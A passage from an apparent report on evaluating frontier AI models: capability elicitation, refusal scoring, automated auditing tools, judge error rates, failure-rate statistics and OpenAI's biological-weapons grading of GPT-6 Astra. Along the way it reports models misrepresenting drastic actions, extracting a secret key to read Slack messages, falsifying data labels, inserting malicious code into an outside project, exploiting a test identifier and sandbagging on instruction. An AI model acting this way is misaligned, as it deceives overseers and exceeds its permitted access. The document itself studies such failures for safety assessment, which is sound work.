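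Whether to allow this feedback depends on the threat. A hacker usually knows at once whether a break-in worked, but a novice growing a virus may wait a long time for an ambiguous result. Repeated attempts can also be risky. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, estimated that OpenAI's gpt-oss model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a copy of software for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

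#### Scaffolds

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models with three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks. For Claude Opus 4.7, the gap between the best and worst scaffold on the harder tasks was 28 percentage points, or 14 if runs that crashed because of a software fault count as failures. For GPT-5.5, the gap was never more than 6 points. The results did not support Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. One scaffold had different web tools from the other two, which may explain part of the gap.

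Other comparisons found smaller effects. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching scaffolds changed results on a popular coding test by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, success rates differed between scaffolds by at most 8 points, although one scaffold could use 40 times as many tokens as another for each task solved.

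METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no clear benefit from two commercial scaffolds over METR's own general-purpose ones. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of statistical resamples and Codex in 14.5%. Quadrupling the token budget for Claude Code barely changed the result. An evaluator can't know in advance whether a new model will do better with a different scaffold, so it's worth trying several before trusting a low score.

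#### Further training

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI retrained gpt-oss before its release, because anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars. On long-form questions about biological threats, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the approximate expert baseline of 20%. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web browsing. In cybersecurity, where the model had never refused, the main training run helped only slightly, and none of the other methods they tried added more than four points.

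In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) achieved much larger gains than Wallace and colleagues with much less computing. Using eight hours on a single high-end chip, they raised an open model's score on puzzles from a high-school hacking contest by more than 40% of its starting value. Their puzzles were easier, though, and their model was weaker than gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues attribute their own small gains to the extensive training on general tasks that gpt-oss had already received.

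#### A lower bound

This is why OpenAI treats any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on ability. Someone may later find a scaffold that gets better results from the same model weights. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out how they were elicited is really a claim about a testing configuration.

A curve of score against effort is therefore the most useful thing an evaluator can publish. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score understates what the model can do. A flat curve is better evidence of a limit, though a different method might still raise the score. AISI also found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a token budget that was adequate for last year's model may be too small for this year's.

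### How to count a refusal

Refusals raise a different problem, because the assessor has to decide how to score an unanswered question. On the 60-question tacit-knowledge test, OpenAI reports a score of 63.33% for GPT-6 Astra, or 90.00% after adjusting for refusals. Those percentages correspond to 38 correct answers, 6 wrong answers and 16 refusals, counting cautious partial answers as refusals. The 80% threshold corresponds to 48 correct answers.

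| How the 16 refusals count | Calculation | Score | Against the 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| As wrong | 38 of 60 | 63% | Below |
| As blind guesses, 1 in 4 correct | 42 of 60 | 70% | Below |
| Not at all | 38 of 44 | 86% | Above |
| As correct | 54 of 60 | 90% | Above |

The same answers put Astra above or below the threshold, depending on whether refusals are counted as wrong or left out. Counting them as wrong assumes that Astra can't answer the questions it refused, which is a bad assumption if someone may find a way around the refusals. Leaving them out assumes that Astra would have done as well on those questions as on the ones it answered.

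Astra would have needed to know the answers to 10 of the 16 questions it refused, or 63%, to reach the threshold. It got 86% of the other 44 right, so it probably has the ability that the threshold marks. However, it may have refused the questions closest to weapons work, and those could be the hardest. The sample is also small, and a score of 86% on 44 questions is compatible with a true rate from about 73% to 94%.

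OpenAI counts refusals as correct and calls the result a conservative upper bound. This errs towards caution, which is sensible for a safety decision, but it makes the scores a poor way to compare models, because a model that refused all 60 questions would score 100%. OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some of Astra's scores mostly to safety training, not new ability. The adjusted score is also an upper bound only for the set-up OpenAI used, because better elicitation might have turned some of the six wrong answers into right ones.

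Testing a helpful-only model would remove most of the guesswork. OpenAI used one for its tests of the Critical threshold, but for the tacit-knowledge test it published adjusted scores from a model that refused more than a quarter of the questions. Its 2025 framework calls for testing a version that has a negligible rate of refusals.

### Leaving room before the next assessment

Even an accurate score goes out of date. Google runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model to the public. For later versions it starts with a lighter check, and it repeats the full assessment only if the model has improved enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. Because a model can improve between full assessments, each of Google's alert thresholds must be far enough below its Critical Capability Level to allow for that improvement. Google calls this gap its safety buffer.

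The size of the buffer depends on how fast models improve and how well the tests elicit their abilities. Suppose an assessor decides that a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours, and the next full assessment is six months away. AISI estimated, using 2.5 million tokens per task, that cybersecurity horizons double every 4.7 months. At that rate they grow 2.4-fold in six months, so the alert should be set at about 17 hours. With 50 million tokens, AISI found the trend for recent models to be about 60% steeper. Horizons would then grow about fourfold in six months, and the alert should be set just under 10 hours. If the developer tests with the smaller budget while attackers use the larger one, its measurements may be too low by a factor of seven, as with the 2 and 14 hours above. The alert should then be set at a measured horizon of about an hour and a half.

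A buffer that large would produce false alarms, which take staff time and may delay a release. Google can test more often instead, and it says it may do so, or adjust the alert thresholds, if progress outpaces the buffer. It also acknowledges that outsiders may put much more effort into elicitation than its own assessors do, except in AI research, where it doubts that anyone will try significantly harder than Google itself. There it may use its own rate of progress as evidence.

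Any buffer based on a trend fails if the trend breaks. METR judged that further development of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would pose low risk under its threat models, after extrapolating the time horizon aggressively over the following six months, but said it could not rule out significant breaks in the trend. Such a break may since have occurred in cybersecurity. AISI estimated in November 2025 that time horizons there doubled every eight months, and later roughly halved that estimate. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then significantly outperformed even the faster trend.

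### Why a test can rule a danger out but rarely establish it

If a model does badly on troubleshooting questions even after testers try hard to help it do well, it probably can't coach a novice through troubleshooting. An assessor who believes that novices need such coaching can then set that threat aside. A good score is much weaker evidence of the threat, because the novice still has to obtain materials, carry out the steps by hand and avoid getting caught. Wallace and colleagues say the same of their hacking tests, where a good result does not guarantee that a model is at High but a poor one strongly suggests that it lacks necessary skills.

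Some invented numbers show the asymmetry. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model could give novices dangerous help. Suppose also that 95% of models with this ability would pass the test, and that half of those without it would pass too, because they know the theory even though they are no use in practice. A fail would then lower the assessor's estimate from 30% to 4%, while a pass would raise it only to 45%.

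OpenAI's work on gpt-oss is a real example of ruling out a risk level. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High for weapons or cyberattack. The cyber evidence was clear, since every model Wallace and colleagues tested on simulated networks scored zero unless it got hints. The biology evidence was more mixed, because the retrained model beat experts on some questions but fell short on debugging protocols. Part of the argument was that it did worse overall than OpenAI's o3, which the company had already placed below High, so that part depends on the earlier assessment of o3 being sound.

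Missing a test's threshold rules out a risk only if the test measures a skill necessary for the harm, the elicitation is as good as an attacker's, the threshold is low enough, and the model isn't deliberately underperforming, which Astra can do when told to. The first condition is stricter than it looks. If each of the four laboratory tests measured a skill every attacker needs, missing one threshold would clear a model. Astra missed one of the four, and OpenAI still treated it as High as a precaution. I think most assessors would do the same, because the tests overlap and none cleanly measures an indispensable skill.

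#### Saturation

A test can't rule anything out once every new model passes it. In the invented example, suppose 95% of harmless models now pass as well. A pass then leaves the chance of danger at 30%, the same as before the test. OpenAI believes that the tacit-knowledge test may have reached this point and that TroubleshootingBench may be close to it, and is considering retiring both.

A saturated test also can't measure how far a model's ability extends beyond the hardest tasks. The longest task in AISI's suite of narrow cyber tasks takes a person 12 hours. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on the longest tasks nearly every time, so AISI's upper estimates of their time horizons are very uncertain. AISI would need longer or harder tasks to narrow those estimates.

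#### Contamination

Contamination means that a test's questions or answers, or material close to them, were in the model's training data. A score is then no longer a reliable lower bound on the model's ability, because the model can repeat an answer it has seen without being able to solve a similar problem. A low score on a contaminated test is still good evidence of inability, perhaps even better than usual. But contamination makes low scores rare, so a harmless model can look dangerous and the developer can't use the test to show otherwise. The size of the effect is often uncertain. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, AISI estimates that, without writing out any reasoning, the model can solve mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, and warns that contamination may have inflated the figure.

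Unpublished questions are the main defence. OpenAI wrote the tacit-knowledge questions with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and never released them. For TroubleshootingBench, it asked scientists for protocols they had used themselves and required them to change at least several steps of any that came from a publication. A model with a web browser can also look up answers, so Wallace and colleagues blocked every site they could find that carried solutions to their hacking puzzles, along with any page that contained the correct answer. Keeping questions secret, however, means that outsiders can't check whether they are good or whether the answer key is right.

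## Automated tests for unsafe behaviour and what a clean result shows

Tests of ability don't show how a model behaves once people use it. A developer also needs to know how often the model gives dangerous help despite its training, deceives its users or ignores a restriction. Nobody can read enough conversations to find out, so developers use programs to run the tests and other models to grade the results. One confirmed failure is enough to show that a model is unsafe. A clean result doesn't prove safety, because it only sets an upper limit on the estimated failure rate under conditions like those of the test.

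### Could a program decide the question?

Rice's theorem, a well-known computer science result from 1953, seems to rule out any safety checker. It concerns what programs do, not how they are written. If some programs have a certain behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has that property. "Never gives out the recipe for a nerve agent" is a property of this kind.

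The theorem doesn't settle the matter for a particular model, because it is about all programs, including ones that use unlimited memory and run forever. A language model with fixed weights reads a limited number of tokens and, if its developer caps the length of its answers, stops after a limited number of steps. If it always picks the most likely next token, a checker could in principle feed it every possible prompt and inspect every answer. In practice there are too many prompts. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of just 20 tokens, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

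Rice's theorem also allows for a cautious checker that approves a program only if it finds a proof of safety. Such a checker never approves an unsafe program, but it rejects some safe ones. The theorem applies more strongly to agents, models that run commands and keep notes in files, because their memory has no fixed limit and the first harmful act could come after any number of steps.

Most products pick each token at random, using probabilities that the network computes. Unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens, none of these probabilities is zero, so any text has some chance of appearing. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate that Microsoft's Phi-4 has a 5 in a trillion chance of answering one demeaning question harmfully. A sensible safety claim therefore has to state a probability, because almost every model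 has some chance of producing harmful text.

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show how a network behaves across a whole range of inputs, instead of trying them one at a time. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford applied it to prototype networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with five inputs and 300 internal units. They proved, for example, that one network always advises a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. They also proved that verifying such properties is NP-complete in general, so every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the network's size. Later tools have handled image classifiers with millions of parameters, but they usually prove something narrow, such as that no tiny change to one picture's pixels will change its label.

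Language models are hard to verify partly because of their size, but also because a verifier needs a formal statement of what to prove, and nobody has one for "helps to make a weapon". An assessor could try to prove that the model never produces text that a second network would label as harmful, but the proof would inherit the second network's mistakes. Proofs are more promising for the software around the model. In 2009, programmers completed a machine-checked proof of seL4, a small operating system kernel. A proof that a sandbox blocks network access holds whatever the model inside it tries, as long as the hardware behaves as the proof assumes.

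### How an automated test runs

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a free tool that automates most of the work of testing for a chosen behaviour. With the check against people included, the process goes like this:

1. A researcher describes the behaviour, such as a model favouring itself when it has to choose between several options. A model expands this into a fuller account of what would count.
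2. A model writes scenarios that might bring the behaviour out, each with a situation, a simulated user and any tools.
3. A model plays the user and makes up the tools' replies, while the model under test responds. The conversation ends when the behaviour appears or the turns run out.
4. A judge model reads each transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 for the behaviour. The share of transcripts scoring at least 7 is the elicitation rate.
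5. People score a sample of the transcripts by hand and compare their scores with the judge's.

Gupta and colleagues hand-scored 40 transcripts. Of the 11 judges they tried, Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to their own ranking, with a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean the same order. They had refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of Claude models, which probably helped Opus 4.1's result. They also used hidden instructions to give models ten different quirks, and Bloom distinguished the altered models from the unaltered ones for nine of them. The exception was self-promotion, where the unaltered model promoted itself about as much as the altered one.

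Several of these steps can go wrong and make a model look safe. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that existing auditor models asked to play a malicious user either refuse or fail to draw out the harm, which leads to optimistic estimates of catastrophic risk. The choice of simulated user also affects scores for milder behaviour. In Bloom, one quirk raised the score by only 1 point when GPT-5 played the user, but by about 6 points when other models played the user.

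### What automated auditors find and miss

Petri, another tool from Anthropic, searches more widely than Bloom. An auditor model starts from a short instruction and improvises a conversation, and it can rewind to try a different approach. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors each ran 181 instructions on every model under test, and three judges scored the resulting 362 transcripts per model. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall. Grok 4 stood out for taking drastic steps nobody had requested and then misrepresenting them when questioned.

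These scores are useful for comparing models, but they don't measure how often Grok 4 deceives its users. The absolute score depends on how many of the instructions create an opening for deception, which Anthropic calls largely arbitrary. When Anthropic rewrote scenarios to make them more realistic, the opportunities for misbehaviour also became less obvious, and some models scored low because they missed them. Anthropic has nevertheless used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, according to *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026). Meridian Labs, an evaluation non-profit, took over the tool in May 2026.

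Measuring how much an auditor misses requires test models whose hidden behaviours are already known. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and then trained them not to admit it. An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. Using ordinary chat, the agent included a correct guess in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which had the model continue many pieces of raw text outside the chat format. With summaries of Petri audits, the overall rate was 30.9%, lower than with ordinary chat. The summaries did help with one behaviour, excessive deference to users, which the agent identified in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using ordinary chat.

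Even the best configuration missed the behaviour in about two runs out of five. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden behaviour of this kind. If an audit that catches such behaviour 58% of the time finds nothing, that chance falls only to about 4.5%. A stronger investigator would probably do better, since Haiku is a small model and was limited to 25,000 tokens. But a frontier model might also be better at hiding things than the Llama model that Sheshadri and colleagues trained.

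#### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried replacing invented scenarios with real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took de-identified ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Because the conversations are a fair sample of recent use, the share of bad replies forecasts the rate after release, and OpenAI can later check that forecast.

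The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It also underestimated "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The method forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attributed most of that error to differences between the simulated environment and the real product.

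Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a similar simulation on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of Astra's flagged runs, a user wanted help with duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages. The monitor flagged neither model at the top severity level, which is for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. In OpenAI's experience, though, only false alarms and synthetic tests have triggered that level, so nobody knows how reliably the monitor would catch a real case.

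### When the judge is wrong

*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a paper on agents with long-term memory, gives enough detail to calculate the error rates of its judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5. A human annotator checked 855 answers and found 83 unsafe. The judge caught 79 of these, a sensitivity of 95%, but also flagged 35 of the 772 safe answers, a false-positive rate of 4.5%. Judge and annotator agreed on 95% of the answers.

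Whether it is good enough depends on how rare the bad behaviour is. The table applies the same two error rates to a million transcripts.

| True rate of unsafe behaviour | Unsafe transcripts | Caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 95,000 | 41,000 | 70% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 45,000 | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 950 | 45,000 | 2% |
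| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 95 | 45,000 | 0.2% |

In the last row, a person checking the flagged transcripts would read almost 500 of them for each real failure. An assessor who took the share of flagged transcripts as the failure rate would report 4.5% instead of 0.01%. Subtracting the expected false alarms doesn't help much, because a check on 772 safe answers only narrows the judge's false-positive rate to between about 3% and 6%. That range is 300 times as wide as the failure rate the assessor is trying to measure.

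A second judge with the same error rates would cut the 45,000 false alarms to about 2,000 if the two judges' mistakes were unrelated, but they may well be related. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four judges from different companies were all more lenient than the stricter clinician, and pooling their verdicts did not clearly improve on the best single judge. People still have to read at least a sample of the flagged transcripts.

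When a test comes back clean, missed failures are a bigger worry than false alarms. In the medical comparison, Claude Opus wrongly passed 16 of 50 answers and wrongly failed 3. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests for human rights violations, a judge called Fanar missed at least 14 violations for every false alarm when it was given no examples. Another judge's built-in safety filter often stopped it from rating misaligned answers. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at spotting explicit violence. A judge that does well on one kind of harm therefore needs a separate check on each other kind.

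Developers often justify using a judge by showing that it agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. *Chain of Risk* (2026) found this level of agreement on 80 examples. But even a judge that raised no false alarms on 80 safe answers could have a false-positive rate of nearly 4%, which is far too high for measuring rare behaviour. The comparison can also overstate the judge's accuracy. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which studied judges of software documentation, found that merging several people's ratings into one label often makes a judge seem to match or beat humans when the humans disagree with each other.

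### Ten thousand runs without a failure

Suppose now that the judge is perfect and that 10,000 test runs produce no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%, which is very close to 3/n for large n. For 10,000 runs the bound is 3 in 10,000, so the model could still fail about 300 times in a million uses. To lower the bound to one failure in 10 million uses, a developer would need 30 million clean runs.

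Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran a simulated research task on Astra for OpenAI. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and in none of 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that false labels would do. The clean result is strong evidence that the explanation helped, but Astra could still falsify labels in up to 150 of every million such runs.

An imperfect judge raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to 3/n divided by the judge's sensitivity. If the judge catches only half of all failures, 10,000 runs without a flag allow up to 600 failures per million.

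The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, but automated tests often repeat a few scenarios many times. Gupta and colleagues found that a scenario which rarely brings out a behaviour gives much the same result on every repeat. If 10,000 clean runs come from only 100 scenarios, the bound on the share of new scenarios that would bring out the behaviour is therefore nearer 3 in 100 than 3 in 10,000.

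Most importantly, the bound covers only uses that resemble the tests. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra went beyond its task in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into an outside open-source project. After AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs. A clean result under one set of instructions may therefore not carry over to another. A model that recognises a test may also behave better in it than it would in real use.

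Looking for unforeseen kinds of misbehaviour requires even more data. Williams and colleagues had about 700,000 real conversations for GPT-5.4, for which 3/n would give a detection limit of about 4 per million. But they assumed that their audit would notice a new behaviour only after ten occurrences, and they allowed for up to ten such behaviours at once, which raised the limit to about 29 per million. At a billion replies a day, a behaviour just below that limit would occur almost 29,000 times a day, and the audit might still miss it.

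#### Attackers choose their inputs

All these bounds treat the inputs as random draws, but attackers choose theirs deliberately. A phrase that defeats a model's refusals might appear in only one ordinary prompt in a billion, so ten thousand random tests would almost certainly miss it. An attacker who found the phrase would use it every time, and could post it online for others to use. The failure rate would then be 100% for anyone using the phrase to attack the model, even though it was one in a billion for ordinary users.

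An ordinary change of wording can make a model far more likely to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had a model reword harmful questions 25 times each, without trying to get round any safeguards. They estimated the chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B at about 1 in 8 million when they asked for the "best way to spread xenophobic attitudes". The chance was 28% when they asked for the "leading method to encourage xenophobic stances".

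Attackers can also repeat a question until the model gives a harmful answer. The same model's most likely answer was harmful for only 1.6% of 313 dangerous questions, but after 10,000 random answers to each question, 74% of the questions had produced at least one harmful answer. Safety figures for a single attempt can therefore be misleading. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted hostile instructions in web pages and other outside content 99.79% of the time in tests. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have an 88% chance of getting through at least once.

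For this reason OpenAI also tests with attackers that adapt to the model's replies, and counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt in a fixed budget. This measures resistance to misuse much better, but the result applies only to those attackers and that budget, and does not put an upper bound on how successful a cleverer attacker could be.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

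A developer can learn more from a clean test by estimating how close each input came to causing a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability, however small, that each test query produces the bad behaviour. It then tracks how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries, and extends the trend to the number expected after release.

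The trend is based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from shorter records. The method assumes that −log Q(n) shrinks as a power of n, where Q(n) is the probability for the worst query in n. The fit uses only the ten riskiest queries in the test.

For example, using invented numbers, suppose the worst query in 100 causes a failure with probability 10⁻⁸, and the worst in 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved with a tenfold increase in queries. If it halves again with each further tenfold increase, the worst query in 10,000 will cause a failure 1% of the time, the worst in 100,000 will do so 10% of the time, and the worst in a million about 32% of the time. Yet a test that tried each of 1,000 queries once would almost certainly find no failures.

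Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly by measuring the probability of one specific harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all settings for this measure, 72% were that close and 34% were too low, which is the dangerous error. A simpler method, fitting a standard bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. In a smaller experiment with complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, they correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would get a harmful answer more than half the time.

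A tenfold error is large, but a developer could still use such a forecast to judge whether to expect one failure a year or thousands. The assumptions are a bigger problem. Test queries must come from the same distribution as real ones, and the test must reach far enough into the tail for the trend to have set in. Because the forecast is fitted to only ten points, a few unusual queries can shift it. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of about 1,000, while a popular model may receive billions of queries a day. They also did not account for attackers who adapt to the model.

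Measuring a tiny failure probability for each query also requires a lot of computation, because a failure with a 1 in 10,000 chance usually takes thousands of samples to appear. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by altering the internal activity of a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often. They sample from the copy and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model is to write it. If half of the copy's answers are harmful, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to write each of them, the original's failure rate is 1 in 10,000. They could estimate rates of that size from 500 samples, but the method requires access to the model's weights, which outside assessors often lack.

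*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare bad behaviour using only the model's replies. The method starts with random prompts, keeps the tenth or so that come closest to producing the behaviour, generates variations on those, and repeats. If a tenth of the prompts pass at each of four rounds, the behaviour has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Ordinary red-teaming, in which testers look for prompts that cause failures, also focuses on the worst cases but doesn't measure how rare they are. Eshra and colleagues have so far measured only excessively long and repetitive replies, and their estimates changed substantially with the source of the random prompts. They therefore offer the numbers for comparing models under identical conditions and warn against reading them as failure rates in real use.

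## Grading biological and chemical weapons capability

In September 2026 OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at High for biological and chemical weapons, the level for models that help novices with known threats. It did not place the model at Critical, the level above, which is for models that help experts create new threats or that work without a human. All the scored tests behind both decisions concern biology. OpenAI prioritizes biology because biological threats could be more severe, and it uses the results as indicators for chemistry too. A model that was unusually good at chemistry could therefore get too low a grade.

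### Why Astra counts as High

The main evidence for High comes from the four tests of laboratory troubleshooting described earlier. Red-teaming, outside testing and earlier laboratory studies support them.

| Test | Expert baseline | Threshold | Raw score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 36 virologists, average 22.1% | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
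| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 19 scientists with PhDs, 80th percentile 54% | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Experts' most common answers, 80% | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 12 scientists with PhDs, 80th percentile 36.4% | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra crossed three of the four thresholds, so OpenAI took the precaution of treating it as High. It crossed the tacit-knowledge threshold only when refusals were counted as correct, and both that test and TroubleshootingBench may be saturated. The other two results are clearer. Astra passed the virology test with a raw score two and a half times the experts' average, but it fell nine or ten questions short of the ProtocolQA threshold even with refusals counted as correct.

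Astra did better on TroubleshootingBench than on ProtocolQA, even though experts found TroubleshootingBench harder. ProtocolQA uses well-known published protocols with glaring errors, while TroubleshootingBench uses unpublished protocols with subtler ones. A model that relied on remembering the literature should do better on ProtocolQA. The two tests had different experts, which may explain part of the discrepancy. "Laboratory troubleshooting" may also cover several skills, with Astra much better at some than others.

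OpenAI has not ruled out that further laboratory studies with people will overturn the High grade. If the grade is too high, Astra will refuse some harmless questions from legitimate biologists. If OpenAI had graded Astra too low, it would have released a dangerous model with weak safeguards, so accepting a High grade on mixed evidence makes sense.

### Four tests for Critical

OpenAI assumes that an expert working on a new biological threat would face several bottlenecks, including coming up with ideas and designing the pathogen. Its four scored tests cover only design. In each test, the model predicts the results of experiments that scientists have already done.

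| What the model predicts | Measure | Astra's best score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether altered shells of a harmless virus used in gene therapy will assemble | Rank correlation | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations affect the activity of a well-studied human protein | R² | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| How readily existing bat coronaviruses enter cells, across many mammals | Composite score | 0.45 | 0.75 |
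| Which mutations will appear next in an evolving virus that infects bacteria, and in its host's DNA | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

A rank correlation of 1 means that the model put every item in the right order, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. An R² of 0.40 means that the model's predictions account for 40% of the variation in the measurements. The negative log-likelihood shows how little probability the model gave to the mutations that later appeared. If the score is an average in natural logarithms, as is usual, Astra's score corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 290,000 for a typical mutation, and the threshold to about 1 in 12,000.

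Astra scored below all four thresholds, so OpenAI concluded that it was not at Critical. Refusals don't explain the low scores, because a helpful-only version that OpenAI ran on three of the tests did only slightly better than the ordinary version on two and slightly worse on the protein test. Astra also scored almost the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the gene-therapy and coronavirus tests. On the protein test, Astra scored 0.40, up from Sol's 0.30, and two more gains of that size would reach the threshold.

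The thresholds are less solid than the scores. For three of the tests, OpenAI says that setting a threshold is difficult and that its approach is preliminary. It based those three partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it also used a statistical baseline for the evolving-virus test. The threshold for the gene-therapy test comes from internal and external expert guidance. Virologists can take the virology test to provide a human score for comparison, but nobody has observed whether an expert becomes more dangerous when a prediction tool's score rises from 0.5 to 0.6. OpenAI publishes the thresholds but not how far the 14 experts disagreed, so a reader can't tell whether 0.60 was a consensus or the middle of a wide range.

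The tests also may not measure something an attacker needs. OpenAI reasons that good predictions reduce trial and error in the laboratory. But a patient, well-funded team could do the extra experiments, and a model that predicts poorly might still help that team with ideas or planning. Missing the four thresholds is good evidence that Astra doesn't remove the design bottleneck, but weaker evidence that it gives experts no dangerous help.

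#### Two tests that OpenAI retired

OpenAI reported two older design tests for the last time with Astra. In one, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one always did, but OpenAI didn't tell the model that. Some interim versions of the model inferred it from an identifier in the test environment that contained the phrase "single_true". A random guess among the 31 possible combinations has a 1 in 31 chance of being right, but knowing that only one protein binds raises the chance to 1 in 5, not far below the old threshold of 30%.

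Astra scored 0% on this test, compared with 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Picking one protein at random every time should score about 20%. A score of zero therefore suggests that Astra was answering in some other way, perhaps by naming several candidates each time, so the score is weak evidence of how much Astra knows about proteins.

In the other retired test, the model designed DNA sequences and a second AI model predicted how well they would work. Astra beat a free design tool 11% of the time, against a threshold of 90%. OpenAI worried that a future model could raise its score by copying the second model's mistakes. Three of the current tests avoid this problem by using unpublished laboratory measurements. But this limits OpenAI to experiments that someone has already done, most of which don't closely resemble the real threat.

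### What SecureBio found

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks and wrote the virology test, examined pre-release versions of Astra for OpenAI, including a helpful-only version. OpenAI switched off its safeguard classifiers for the capability tests.

Astra did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on tests of knowledge. Its score on the virology test was 57.8%, the highest SecureBio had seen, after SecureBio excluded the questions Astra refused to answer. Astra scored 65.9% on a test about human pathogens, compared with Sol's 66.5%, and 61.6% on another biology test, compared with Sol's 67.6%.

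Progress was clearer on longer tasks. SecureBio had the models rebuild biological AI models from published papers without help. Astra's helpful-only version reached 83% of the published performance on six such tasks, compared with 69% for Sol. The Astra versions were the first models to produce workable protein designs within SecureBio's limits on time and computing power.

SecureBio also tests whether a model could get around the screening that DNA-synthesis companies use to catch dangerous orders. The helpful-only versions of Astra and Sol had nearly the same average score, at 0.728 and 0.726. But Astra gave the first answer to receive full marks on both of SecureBio's criteria. SecureBio's experts could not tell whether the approach would work in practice, because they had doubts about its efficiency and reliability. A single success like this matters more than the average, because an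 attacker can ask many times and keep the best answer, although recognizing the best answer might take expertise.

A model can also reach Critical by completing the whole engineering process without a human. OpenAI's four tests don't directly measure whether a model can do this. The gains on long tasks are relevant because completing the process depends on carrying out long tasks reliably.

### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2

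Anthropic calls its threshold for non-novel weapons CB-1 and its threshold for novel weapons CB-2. A model crosses CB-2 if it can replace scarce experts.

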